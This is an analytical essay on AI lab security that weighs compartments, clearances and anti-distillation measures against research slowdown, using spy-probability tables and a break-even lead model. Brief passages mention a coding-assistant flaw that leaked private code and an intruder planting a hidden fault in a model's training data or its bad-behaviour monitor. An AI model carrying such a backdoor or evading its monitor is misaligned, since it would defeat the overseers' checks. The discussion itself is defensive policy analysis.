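OpenAI restricted knowledge of o1 within the company during development. But the model's release in September 2024 showed that training a model to reason at length worked. Several labs followed within months, some using several times less computing power for training, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The same analysis cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had made little information public.

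Compartments are worth more for protecting insights that leave no visible trace in a product than for protecting features that users can see. A lab can't hide a feature it sells, except by delaying the release and losing revenue. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast the idea of a reasoning model, which outsiders notice immediately, with a subtle training trick that outsiders may never detect.

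Leaks through publications are simpler to stop, because the lab decides what to publish. Google DeepMind's embargo on papers doesn't require it to separate its teams. Compartments could make paper review worse, since a reviewer who can't see another team's work may not notice that a harmless-looking paper reveals that team's method.

### Distillation

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reported that the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Moonshot allegedly used 18 American models. The companies spread their requests over many accounts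 and sent them through intermediaries to avoid detection.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes a campaign of more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Compartments would do little to stop this kind of leak, because MiniMax was collecting answers from a product that Anthropic sells. It didn't need to reach Anthropic's researchers or know how they had built the model, and dividing the staff into compartments wouldn't have changed Claude's answers. A compartment might help hide the methods a lab uses to spot distillers, but it would involve only a small security team.

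The defences that work against distillation operate outside the research teams. A lab can block suspicious accounts, hide the model's detailed reasoning, or sell its strongest models only to customers it has vetted. These measures may lose sales and annoy honest customers, but they don't stop researchers from talking to each other.

#### How much does it help the rivals?

American officials and people close to the Chinese companies disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for a November report, which appeared in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A US official told Reuters that the US government thinks distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor,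 alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer. The agencies' records of requests can't settle the disagreement either, because they show how much a company collected but not how much its models improved.

Experiments with open models give some idea of how much distillation helps a rival. DeepSeek's R1, which uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time, scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Epoch AI reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. The smallest model came much closer to R1 on a mathematics test, scoring 83.9% against 97.3%, so a rival that looks close on one benchmark may be well behind on others. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs several times over, but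 not tenfold. The Chinese companies it examined have roughly a tenth of the computing power of the leading American ones.

The value of distillation also depends on how much text is collected. Distilling R1 took about 4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged that DeepSeek's use of Claude, as reported by Anthropic, was too small to make much difference to DeepSeek's next model.

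Distillation may also be becoming less useful. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that copied answers mostly give a model a starting point, and that the big improvements now come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) adds that copying works badly on long tasks, because a model trained by trial and error has learned to recover from its own mistakes, while a model that imitates it has mostly seen the steps that went right. The paper still leaves open how much of a lead distillation can erase.

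If the US official is right, a lockdown would leave the largest channel open and preserve little of the lead. Compartments might protect more if the people familiar with Chinese developers are right, but only if the other advances came from American labs, and some of them surely came from the Chinese companies themselves.

### People who leave and people who talk

Former employees take what they remember with them, and the experts at the RAND workshop thought that even the weakest class of attacker could exploit this. Some may not realize that what they know is secret. A clearance doesn't stop staff from accepting a competitor's offer, and California, where most of the leading American labs are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that bar them from doing so. Compartments would help a good deal, because each person who left would know fewer of the lab's methods.

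In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. It then sued OpenAI. A federal judge dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026, finding that xAI had not adequately alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself, but let xAI amend its complaint. The engineer had helped develop and train Grok, so he presumably needed much of the information he is accused of taking. Compartments could have restricted his access to other projects, but he would still have had access to the files for his own work.

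Casual talk moves know-how between competitors even when nobody is spying. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) explains that engineers often need specialized, unpublished knowledge that can be slow and expensive to work out themselves. They ask engineers at competing firms, who are often the people most likely to have it. Compartments reduce the number of people who could answer such a question, and a rule against discussing work outside the building discourages the rest from answering.

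But a lab that stops its researchers from talking with outsiders will also hear less about what others have tried. A lab well ahead of its rivals loses less from this than one level with them.

An intelligence officer can use the same habits by starting a friendly technical conversation, perhaps at a conference dinner, and steering it towards the secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this elicitation, and the researcher may never know it happened. Training staff to recognize it would take them a few hours, while a compartment restricts them every day, so it makes sense to try training first.

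### Hackers and listening devices

The experts at the RAND workshop thought that even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and outside software containing malicious code. Compartments limit what an attacker can reach with one stolen account, but fixing the passwords and settings keeps attackers from getting in that way and hardly affects research.

Some leaks come from unguarded copies of an insight, which might be in a researcher's notebook, an abandoned code branch, a draft conference talk or a grant application. Information can also leak through AI tools. In 2025, security researchers found a flaw in GitHub's coding assistant that let an attacker extract source code and passwords from private projects. Giving each compartment its own assistant would limit what an attack like this could expose.

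Offline computers in a secure building would block most remote attacks. The building would also protect against stranger methods, such as recovering speech from silent, high-speed video of a crisp packet that the sound made vibrate. Researchers at MIT have done this, but that doesn't show that spies use the method against AI labs. A lab whose staff still discuss their work at parties has easier leaks to fix.

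Weights are different because a thief has to move terabytes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding weights and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. The company also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These measures did not require compartments between research teams.

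### Recruited insiders

The best-documented theft at an AI company is the Google case that Aschenbrenner cited. Prosecutors indicted the engineer, Linwei Ding, in 2024 (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In January 2026, a federal jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had copied more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, while he was secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies.

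Ding's job developing software for Google's supercomputing data centres gave him legitimate access to confidential material about them. Compartments might have limited his access to the parts he worked on. Software that detected the uploads would have been a more direct remedy and interfered less with his colleagues. Building controls were not much help. According to prosecutors, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office to make it look as though he was there when he was in China. Requiring a US clearance would have excluded Ding because he was a Chinese national, but it would also have excluded every honest colleague who wasn't a US citizen.

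The case concerned computing infrastructure, not methods for training models, so it provides little evidence of how often people steal the insights labs most want to compartmentalize.

#### How likely is at least one spy?

In *Security Forecast*, which accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) quantified this danger for an imaginary leading American company. He assumed that about 1,000 of its staff had broad access to secrets, meaning access to more than a tenth of the most useful 20 kilobytes (about 3,000 words) of information from the past month. He expected the number to reach about 2,000 through 2026, then fall to 200 and later about 100 in 2027, as AI took over research and the company restricted its staff.

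Dean also assumed that 0.5% of these people were passing secrets to China, either as spies or under pressure, and that the share would peak at 1% in 2026. He chose 0.5% because it roughly matched the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's 1,000 most important workers. Nobody has measured the actual share at any AI lab.

If each person is compromised independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one spy among *n* people is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The last row adds a group of 30 to represent a compartment around a single breakthrough.

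| People with access | Average number of spies at 0.5% | Chance of at least one at 0.5% | Chance of at least one at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 1 | 63% | 87% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 39% | 63% |
| 30 | 0.15 | 14% | 26% |

A lab can get some of this benefit without removing anyone. Suppose it divides 1,000 people into ten equal compartments, each with a tenth of its insights. The lab will still almost certainly contain a spy, but each compartment has only a 39% chance of containing one, so on average the lab loses 39% of its insights instead of nearly all of them. If ten executives can see everything, there is about a 5% chance that at least one is a spy who could leak every insight.

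Better vetting has a similar effect. If background checks halved the share of spies to 0.25%, the chance that a compartment of 100 people includes at least one spy would fall from 39% to 22%, the same as halving the compartment to 50 people. Vetting is slow, but colleagues who pass can still talk to each other. It also misses some spies. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside the US Defense Intelligence Agency, and Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, both had clearances.

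The calculation's weakest assumption is independence. A spy agency chooses its targets, so if only 100 people know the secrets, it will concentrate on them, and the share it recruits will probably rise. If doubling its effort on each person raised the share to 1%, the chance of at least one spy among those 100 would go back up to 63%. Spies can also recruit friends and relatives, as the Soviet network did with Greenglass. Such clustering makes a given compartment more likely to have no spy, but a compartment that does have one is more likely to have several.

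#### The forecast so far

Some of Dean's predictions have held up well. He expected China to stay about six months behind until early 2027, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. He expected American companies to restrict outbound connections from their data centres in 2026, and Anthropic has done so.

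He also expected China to start combining its AI companies into a single national project around mid-2026. That doesn't seem to have happened, as the US agencies still named six separate companies in September and described Beijing as encouraging distillation without directing it. The forecast has China stealing an American model's weights in early 2027, which is too soon to judge.

Dean's estimate of 1,000 people with broad access may be too high for some labs. Anthropic limits who knows its compute multipliers and OpenAI uses tents, so both labs may already have part of the protection that Dean expected in 2027. If so, stricter compartments would add less than the table suggests. The number of spies is the hardest part of the forecast to check, because a lab doesn't know about the ones it hasn't caught.

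### What rivals would learn anyway

Stopping a leak helps only until the rival learns the same thing another way. In a 1985 survey of 100 American firms in ordinary industry, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew the details of a new product or process within about a year. The survey is old and the figures are averages, but they suggest that companies have long had trouble keeping secrets for more than a year or so.

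AI insights may not last even that long. AlphaFold 2 and o1 both had close imitations within months. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months. This gap doesn't measure how quickly rivals learn particular methods, because they can match a model's performance without learning how it was achieved. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some insights to give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

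Suppose a lab discovers a training method in January and releases a model that uses it in June, and a rival would work out the method from the model by October. A compartment that stops a spy from sending out the method in February protects it for eight months. One that stops a departing researcher from taking it in September protects it for only a month. After October, the compartment no longer protects the method but still slows the lab. If customers can't detect the method and the rival wouldn't find it until two years after the lab did, stopping the spy in February protects it for 23 months.

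A lab should reserve its compartments for insights that are hard to see in the product and hard to rediscover, such as a recipe for cleaning data. It could give each compartment an expiry date based on when it expects rivals to catch up, and open the compartment early if a rival publishes the idea.

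## When does secrecy preserve more lead than it costs?

A lab that accepts a 10% slowdown loses 1.2 months of research progress a year. Secrecy increases its lead over a rival only if it sets the rival back by more than that. Comparing the two losses requires five numbers. Nobody has measured any of them well, but simple arithmetic can show which matter most.

### The break-even slowdown

Count all progress in months of work at the lab's ordinary pace. Let *s* be the slowdown and *u* the months of progress that the rival gets from the lab's leaks each month. Secrecy blocks a share *b* of that progress and stays in force for *T* months. Setting it up also delays the lab once, by *D* months. The lab then loses *sT* + *D* months of progress and the rival loses *buT*, so the lead changes by

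*T*(*bu* − *s*) − *D*.

Apart from the one-off delay, secrecy therefore increases the lab's lead only if *s* is smaller than *bu*. Suppose the rival matches the lab's pace, making one month of progress every month, with 0.3 months of that coming from leaks. If secrecy blocks half the leakage, the rival loses 0.15 months of progress every month, so the lab breaks even if secrecy slows it by 15%.

A fairly short delay can take years to recover. With a slowdown of 10%, the lead in this example grows by 0.05 months every month. If setting up the rules delays the lab by 1.5 months, about as long as Anthropic's six-week postponement, the lab needs 30 months to recover the lost time. If it dropped the rules after one year, its lead would be 0.9 months shorter than if it had never adopted them.

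The formula slightly understates the case for secrecy, because a slower lab also produces less for its rival to copy. Accounting for this raises the break-even slowdown in the example from 15% to just under 18%.

In arguing for lockdown, Aschenbrenner in effect sets both *u* and *b* at 1, the most favourable values possible. A lockdown that slows research by 10% then adds 0.9 months to the lead every month. If *u* and *b* are both 0.5, it adds 0.15 months, a sixth as much. His conclusion still holds at those values, but it fails if either is much lower.

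### A rival that only copies

If a rival does no research and only reproduces what the lab did six months earlier, it stays six months behind however slowly the lab works. But if the lab works at 80% speed, those six months contain only 4.8 months of full-speed progress. To keep a lead of six months' full-speed progress, the lab has to lengthen the copying lag to 7.5 months (6 ÷ 0.8). A 20% slowdown therefore requires a 25% longer lag, and a 10% slowdown requires an 11% longer one.

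Compartments might add six weeks to the rival's lag if the rival copies through spies. If it copies from the product, the lag starts when the lab releases its model, and compartments won't lengthen it. The lab could instead gain the six weeks by releasing each model later, which would lose it some revenue but wouldn't slow its researchers.

### A rival that does its own research

Against a rival that learns nothing from leaks, *u* is zero and any slowdown is a pure loss. A 10% slowdown sets the lab back 1.2 months every year relative to such a rival, on top of the one-off delay.

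No competitor develops everything independently, but a lab can face a domestic competitor that relies mostly on its own research and a foreign one that copies the lab's work. The same secrecy rules would then lengthen the lab's lead over the foreign company and shorten its lead over the domestic one.

### Research that speeds up

The formula assumes a steady pace of research. If AI does more and more of the work, a lab that is behind also has weaker AI to help it catch up. Suppose better AI doubles research speed every six months. A lab 1.5 months late would then work at about 84% of the pace it would otherwise have had. It would stay 1.5 months late on the calendar, but after a year that delay would equal about 5.5 months of work at the original pace.

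This example is more extreme than anything yet observed, because METR estimates that Anthropic's pace took about a year to double. At that rate, a lab that is 1.5 months late works at 92% of its potential pace. The real delay may also be much shorter than the postponement of a training run. If Lifland's median of two or three days is right, the lab would work at about 99% of its potential pace even if that pace doubled every six months.

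Acceleration makes leaks more harmful too. If research speed doubles every six months, a rival six months behind works at half the leader's pace. If leaks cut the gap to three months, the rival works at 71% of the leader's pace.

Acceleration also limits how long a lab has to recover from the one-off delay. If the most important year of AI development begins 12 months from now, rules that take 30 months to make up for that delay will leave the lab with a smaller lead during that year. This is an argument against a late, disruptive crackdown, but not against measures that are quick to set up.

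### How far ahead are the leaders?

The two leading American labs are almost level. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied in November 2026 at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, one point equals about 26 days of progress.

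If two labs start level and one works 10% slower, the slower lab will be about 1.4 points behind on Epoch AI's capabilities index after a year. Outsiders could easily miss a gap that small. The index's uncertainty range for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, ran from 148.8 to 157.2.

Labs also differ in how fast they improve. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, July 2026) estimated that Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year and OpenAI 14.3. Anthropic's figure falls to 18.1 without Mythos Preview, a model whose score the analyst had to estimate. Even at that lower rate, Anthropic could slow down by 10% and still improve faster than OpenAI. A lab improving that quickly can accept more secrecy than one that is struggling to keep up.

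The American lead over China is harder to measure. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, seemed to shrink it, but by how much depends on the test. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, gives 58% of the weight in its index to agent tasks and short programming problems, which Kimi K3 does well. Epoch's index covers a broader range of abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two other Chinese models on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks.

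| Comparison | Measured by | Chinese models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, average since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months |
| Epoch's index, Kimi K3 | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3 | scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Cybersecurity tasks, two models from Z.AI and DeepSeek | AISI | 4 to 5 months |
| Epoch's index, time needed to match Mythos Preview | scaling01 | 8.6 to 11 months |

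The first four rows show how long ago American models had the ability that Chinese models have now. The last row estimates the time from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, to the date when Chinese models should match it. This forward gap is more useful to a lab considering secrecy because it shows how long the lead would last if the lab made no further progress. It is also less certain, since it assumes that current trends continue.

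Averages also hide large differences between fields. In a British and American study of cyberattack ability, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A government worried about cyberattacks would therefore see a larger lead than a company selling programming tools.

Reports from the autumn disagree about whether the gap between Chinese and US models is narrowing. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. But a gap that small can still represent months of work, since 3% of a score of 160 on Epoch's index is nearly five points, or about four months at the recent rate of progress. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may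 fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

Six months is a reasonable working figure for the American lead, and anything from four to nine months is plausible. These measurements cover only models that outsiders can test. As scaling01 points out, American labs may be holding back stronger ones, so the lead inside the labs could be longer.

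### Which guess decides the answer?

The hardest number to estimate is *u*, the progress a rival gets from leaks. The Soviet bomb project gives a rough historical comparison. Espionage probably saved it 12 to 24 months between Stalin's order of September 1942 and the test of August 1949. Spread over those 83 months, that is 0.14 to 0.29 months of progress per month.

Chinese AI companies must be making up for their shortage of chips somehow, since their models stay within months of the American ones. Leaks could explain part of this, but analysts also credit the companies' own efficiency, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Catching up may also be easier than leading, because the leader's products show which directions work. A range of 0.1 to 0.5 for *u* seems reasonable.

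The share blocked, *b*, depends on which leaks help the rival most. Compartments do almost nothing to stop distillation. If distillation supplies half of what the rival gets from leaks and compartments stop 60% of the rest, *b* is only 0.3. With *u* at 0.3, the break-even slowdown is 9%, just below the 10% that Aschenbrenner assumed.

The next table changes one number at a time and keeps the others at their middle values: *u* = 0.3, *b* = 0.5, *s* = 10%, *D* = 1.5 months and *T* = 24 months. With all five at their middle values, secrecy shortens the lead by 0.3 months.

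| Number changed | Low value | Change in lead (months) | High value | Change in lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress from leaks, *u* | 0.1 | −2.7 | 0.5 | +2.1 |
| Share blocked, *b* | 0.2 | −2.5 | 0.7 | +1.1 |
| Slowdown, *s* | 3% | +1.4 | 25% | −3.9 |
| One-off delay, *D* | 0 months | +1.2 | 3 months | −1.8 |
| Duration, *T* | 12 months | −0.9 | 36 months | +0.3 |

The result depends more on the leakage prevented than on the slowdown. The slowdown makes the largest difference of any single input, with *u* close behind, but the leakage prevented is *u* multiplied by *b*, and both are uncertain. The lead shrinks by 3.4 months if both are at their low values and grows by 4.5 months if both are at their high values.

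If every value of *u*, *b* and *s* in these ranges is equally likely and the three are independent, *bu* exceeds *s* about 47% of the time, before subtracting the one-off delay. The ranges are judgments, so the 47% mostly reflects uncertainty about the three values.

A lab can measure part of its own slowdown from its records, but *u* is harder to estimate because the evidence is inside rival companies. Canary traps might reveal a few leaks. Intelligence agencies may know more, and a lab considering strict compartments should ask them before accepting a large slowdown.

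#### Protection without the slowdown

Some defences slow a rival without dividing the lab's researchers. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but new American restrictions on computing power could delay the release into 2027.

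If those safeguards set Z.AI back by even one month, they added as much to the lead as 20 months of lockdown did in the first example, where the lead grew by 0.05 months every month. However, this rests on one anonymous source, and a model with about three trillion parameters could be late for many reasons. Z.AI also released a smaller model in the meantime, and said a new design let that model match others about three to four times its size.

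Limits on chips may slow rivals even more. Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases, and people familiar with the company told the same reporters that it expects that gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing. Chip limits have diplomatic and commercial drawbacks, but they don't prevent researchers at an American lab from comparing results with each other.

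### Four ways to guard a lab

A lab can guard only its weights, or also keep outsiders away from its research while letting its own staff talk freely, as Los Alamos did. It can add compartments around a few especially valuable insights, or compartmentalize all its research and require clearances and secure buildings for it.

The table lists a plausible slowdown, share of leakage blocked and one-off delay for each arrangement, along with the resulting change in lead after two years. Each arrangement includes the measures in the rows above it. The figures are guesses informed by the evidence on contact, approvals and leaks, and nobody has tested them at a lab.

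| Arrangement | Slowdown | Leakage blocked | One-off delay (months) | Change in lead if *u* = 0.1 | If *u* = 0.3 | If *u* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding weights only | 1% | None | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Closed lab, open inside | 3% | 25% | 0.5 | −0.6 | +0.6 | +2.4 |
| Compartments for a few insights | 5% | 40% | 1 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +3.6 |
| Compartments throughout | 20% | 60% | 1.5 | −4.9 | −2.0 | +2.3 |

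Guarding weights looks pointless here because the table counts only leaked insights.

Protecting weights is a kind of insurance. Suppose stealing them would erase a six-month lead. Measures that shorten the lead by 0.7 months are then worthwhile if they reduce the chance of theft by more than 12 percentage points. That seems achievable if the danger is as great as security specialists think. Dean polled people at AI security workshops and found strong agreement that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. But stolen weights go out of date, so for now a theft would probably erase less than six months.

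At *u* = 0.3, a closed lab and one with a few compartments do almost equally well. A lab with one especially valuable secret that customers can't detect should probably add a compartment for it. A lab whose progress comes from hundreds of small improvements would have trouble deciding which ones to compartmentalize.

Moving from a few compartments to full compartmentalization (the third and fourth arrangements in the table) blocks another 20% of the leakage but slows research by another 15 percentage points. That is worthwhile only if *u* is above about 0.85, meaning that the rival gets nearly all its progress from leaks.

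This result depends heavily on the 20% slowdown. If full compartmentalization slows research by only 10%, it lengthens the lead by 0.4 months when *u* is 0.3, and it preserves more lead than a few compartments do once *u* passes about 0.35. Someone who thinks that Chinese labs rely mainly on stolen insights and that researchers adapt well to secrecy can therefore reasonably favour full compartmentalization.

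#### Time for safety

Aschenbrenner wants a longer lead partly so that labs have time to make powerful systems safe. But strict secrecy rules would also slow the safety work. Many safety researchers need to run experiments on the newest model, and each person with that access gives a thief another possible way to steal it. If the work takes six months in an open lab and secrecy cuts its pace by 20%, it will take 7.5 months, so the lead has to grow by 1.5 months to leave enough time for the same work.

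Even a much longer lead is of little use if, as Kokotajlo fears, nobody who could spot a dangerous fault is allowed to see the system.

Supporters of strict security rightly point out that an intruder who can reach a lab's training data might plant a hidden fault in the model, or in the software that monitors it for bad behaviour. Safety researchers can't rely on their results if a hostile state can tamper with them. Controlling who may change data and code would deal with much of this threat, though, without stopping researchers from reading each other's results.

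### What one lab loses and a country gains

Suppose two American labs are equally advanced, and only one adopts secrecy rules that slow its research by 10%. After a year it is 1.2 months behind the other, and its customers and investors may start to leave. With *u* at 0.3 and *b* at 0.5, it has also gained 0.6 months on its Chinese rival, leaving aside the one-off delay. That gain benefits the country, but the lab bears the loss from falling behind its American competitor.

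The lab may not gain on its Chinese rival if the other American lab is still easy to steal from, because the leading labs work on similar problems and often know similar things. If the Chinese company can get half of the blocked insights from the second lab, the effective value of *b* falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Secrecy then slows the Chinese company by only 0.075 months per month, which is less than it slows the lab itself. The lab would lose 0.3 months of lead a year over the Chinese company, as well as 1.2 months a year over its American competitor.

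If both labs must follow the same rules, neither falls behind the other, and both gain on the Chinese rival. This is the strongest part of Aschenbrenner's argument, and it explains why a lab might support a law requiring rules it would never adopt alone. In 2025 Dean likewise thought that American companies benefited more from giving staff broad access to weights than from restricting it. He expected their incentives to change in 2026, when models would speed up AI research enough for a lead to compound.

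Common rules would also limit how much American labs learn from each other through job moves and conversations between friends, a drawback that Aschenbrenner's argument leaves out. If each lab gets 0.1 months of progress a month this way and the rules block half of it, each slows by another 5 percentage points, for a total of 15%. That equals the break-even slowdown, so the country's gain disappears. A law should therefore concentrate on the methods that foreign intelligence services use, such as hacking and recruiting staff, and interfere as little as possible with ordinary hiring.

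Identical rules would also burden small labs more than large ones, which can spread the cost of guards, transfer offices and internal software over thousands of staff. A law could instead require every lab to withstand a given class of attacker and let each lab choose how. Regulators would then have to test the defences, which is harder than checking whether a building has been accredited.

Even a fair rule would fail against a foreign rival that doesn't need leaks. If Chinese companies are catching up mainly through their own efficiency, slowing every American lab by 10% would let the Chinese companies gain 1.2 months a year. Supporters and opponents of common rules therefore both need to know how much of China's progress comes from American secrets that the rules could protect.

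### Starting the slow work early

Some parts of a lockdown take so long that a lab can't wait to start them until it is sure it needs them. Clearances take roughly five to eight months, and accrediting secure buildings takes 12 to 18 months. Dean expected even a top-priority government effort to need about a year to raise the protection of weights from level 3 to level 5.

If a rival suddenly begins to steal much more, that wait could shrink the lab's lead. With *u* at 0.6, rules that blocked 60% of the leakage would deny the rival 0.36 months of progress every month. A lab that took a year to put them in place would let the rival gain about 4.3 months of progress that the rules would have blocked.

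The lab can do much of this work while its research stays open, including applying for clearances, building and accrediting rooms, and writing the software that handles access requests. If this cuts the one-off delay from 1.5 months to 0.5, the time needed to recover that delay in the first example falls from 30 months to 10. If the danger never arrives, the lab will have wasted some money on the rooms but little research time.

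Preparation can do some harm. Staff who can't get a clearance may leave once they see that the lab is planning around people who can, and managers who have paid for secure rooms may feel they ought to use them. The lab can reduce both problems by deciding in advance what would trigger the stricter rules. Two sensible triggers would be a stolen recipe turning up at a competitor and a model that can do most of the lab's research by itself.
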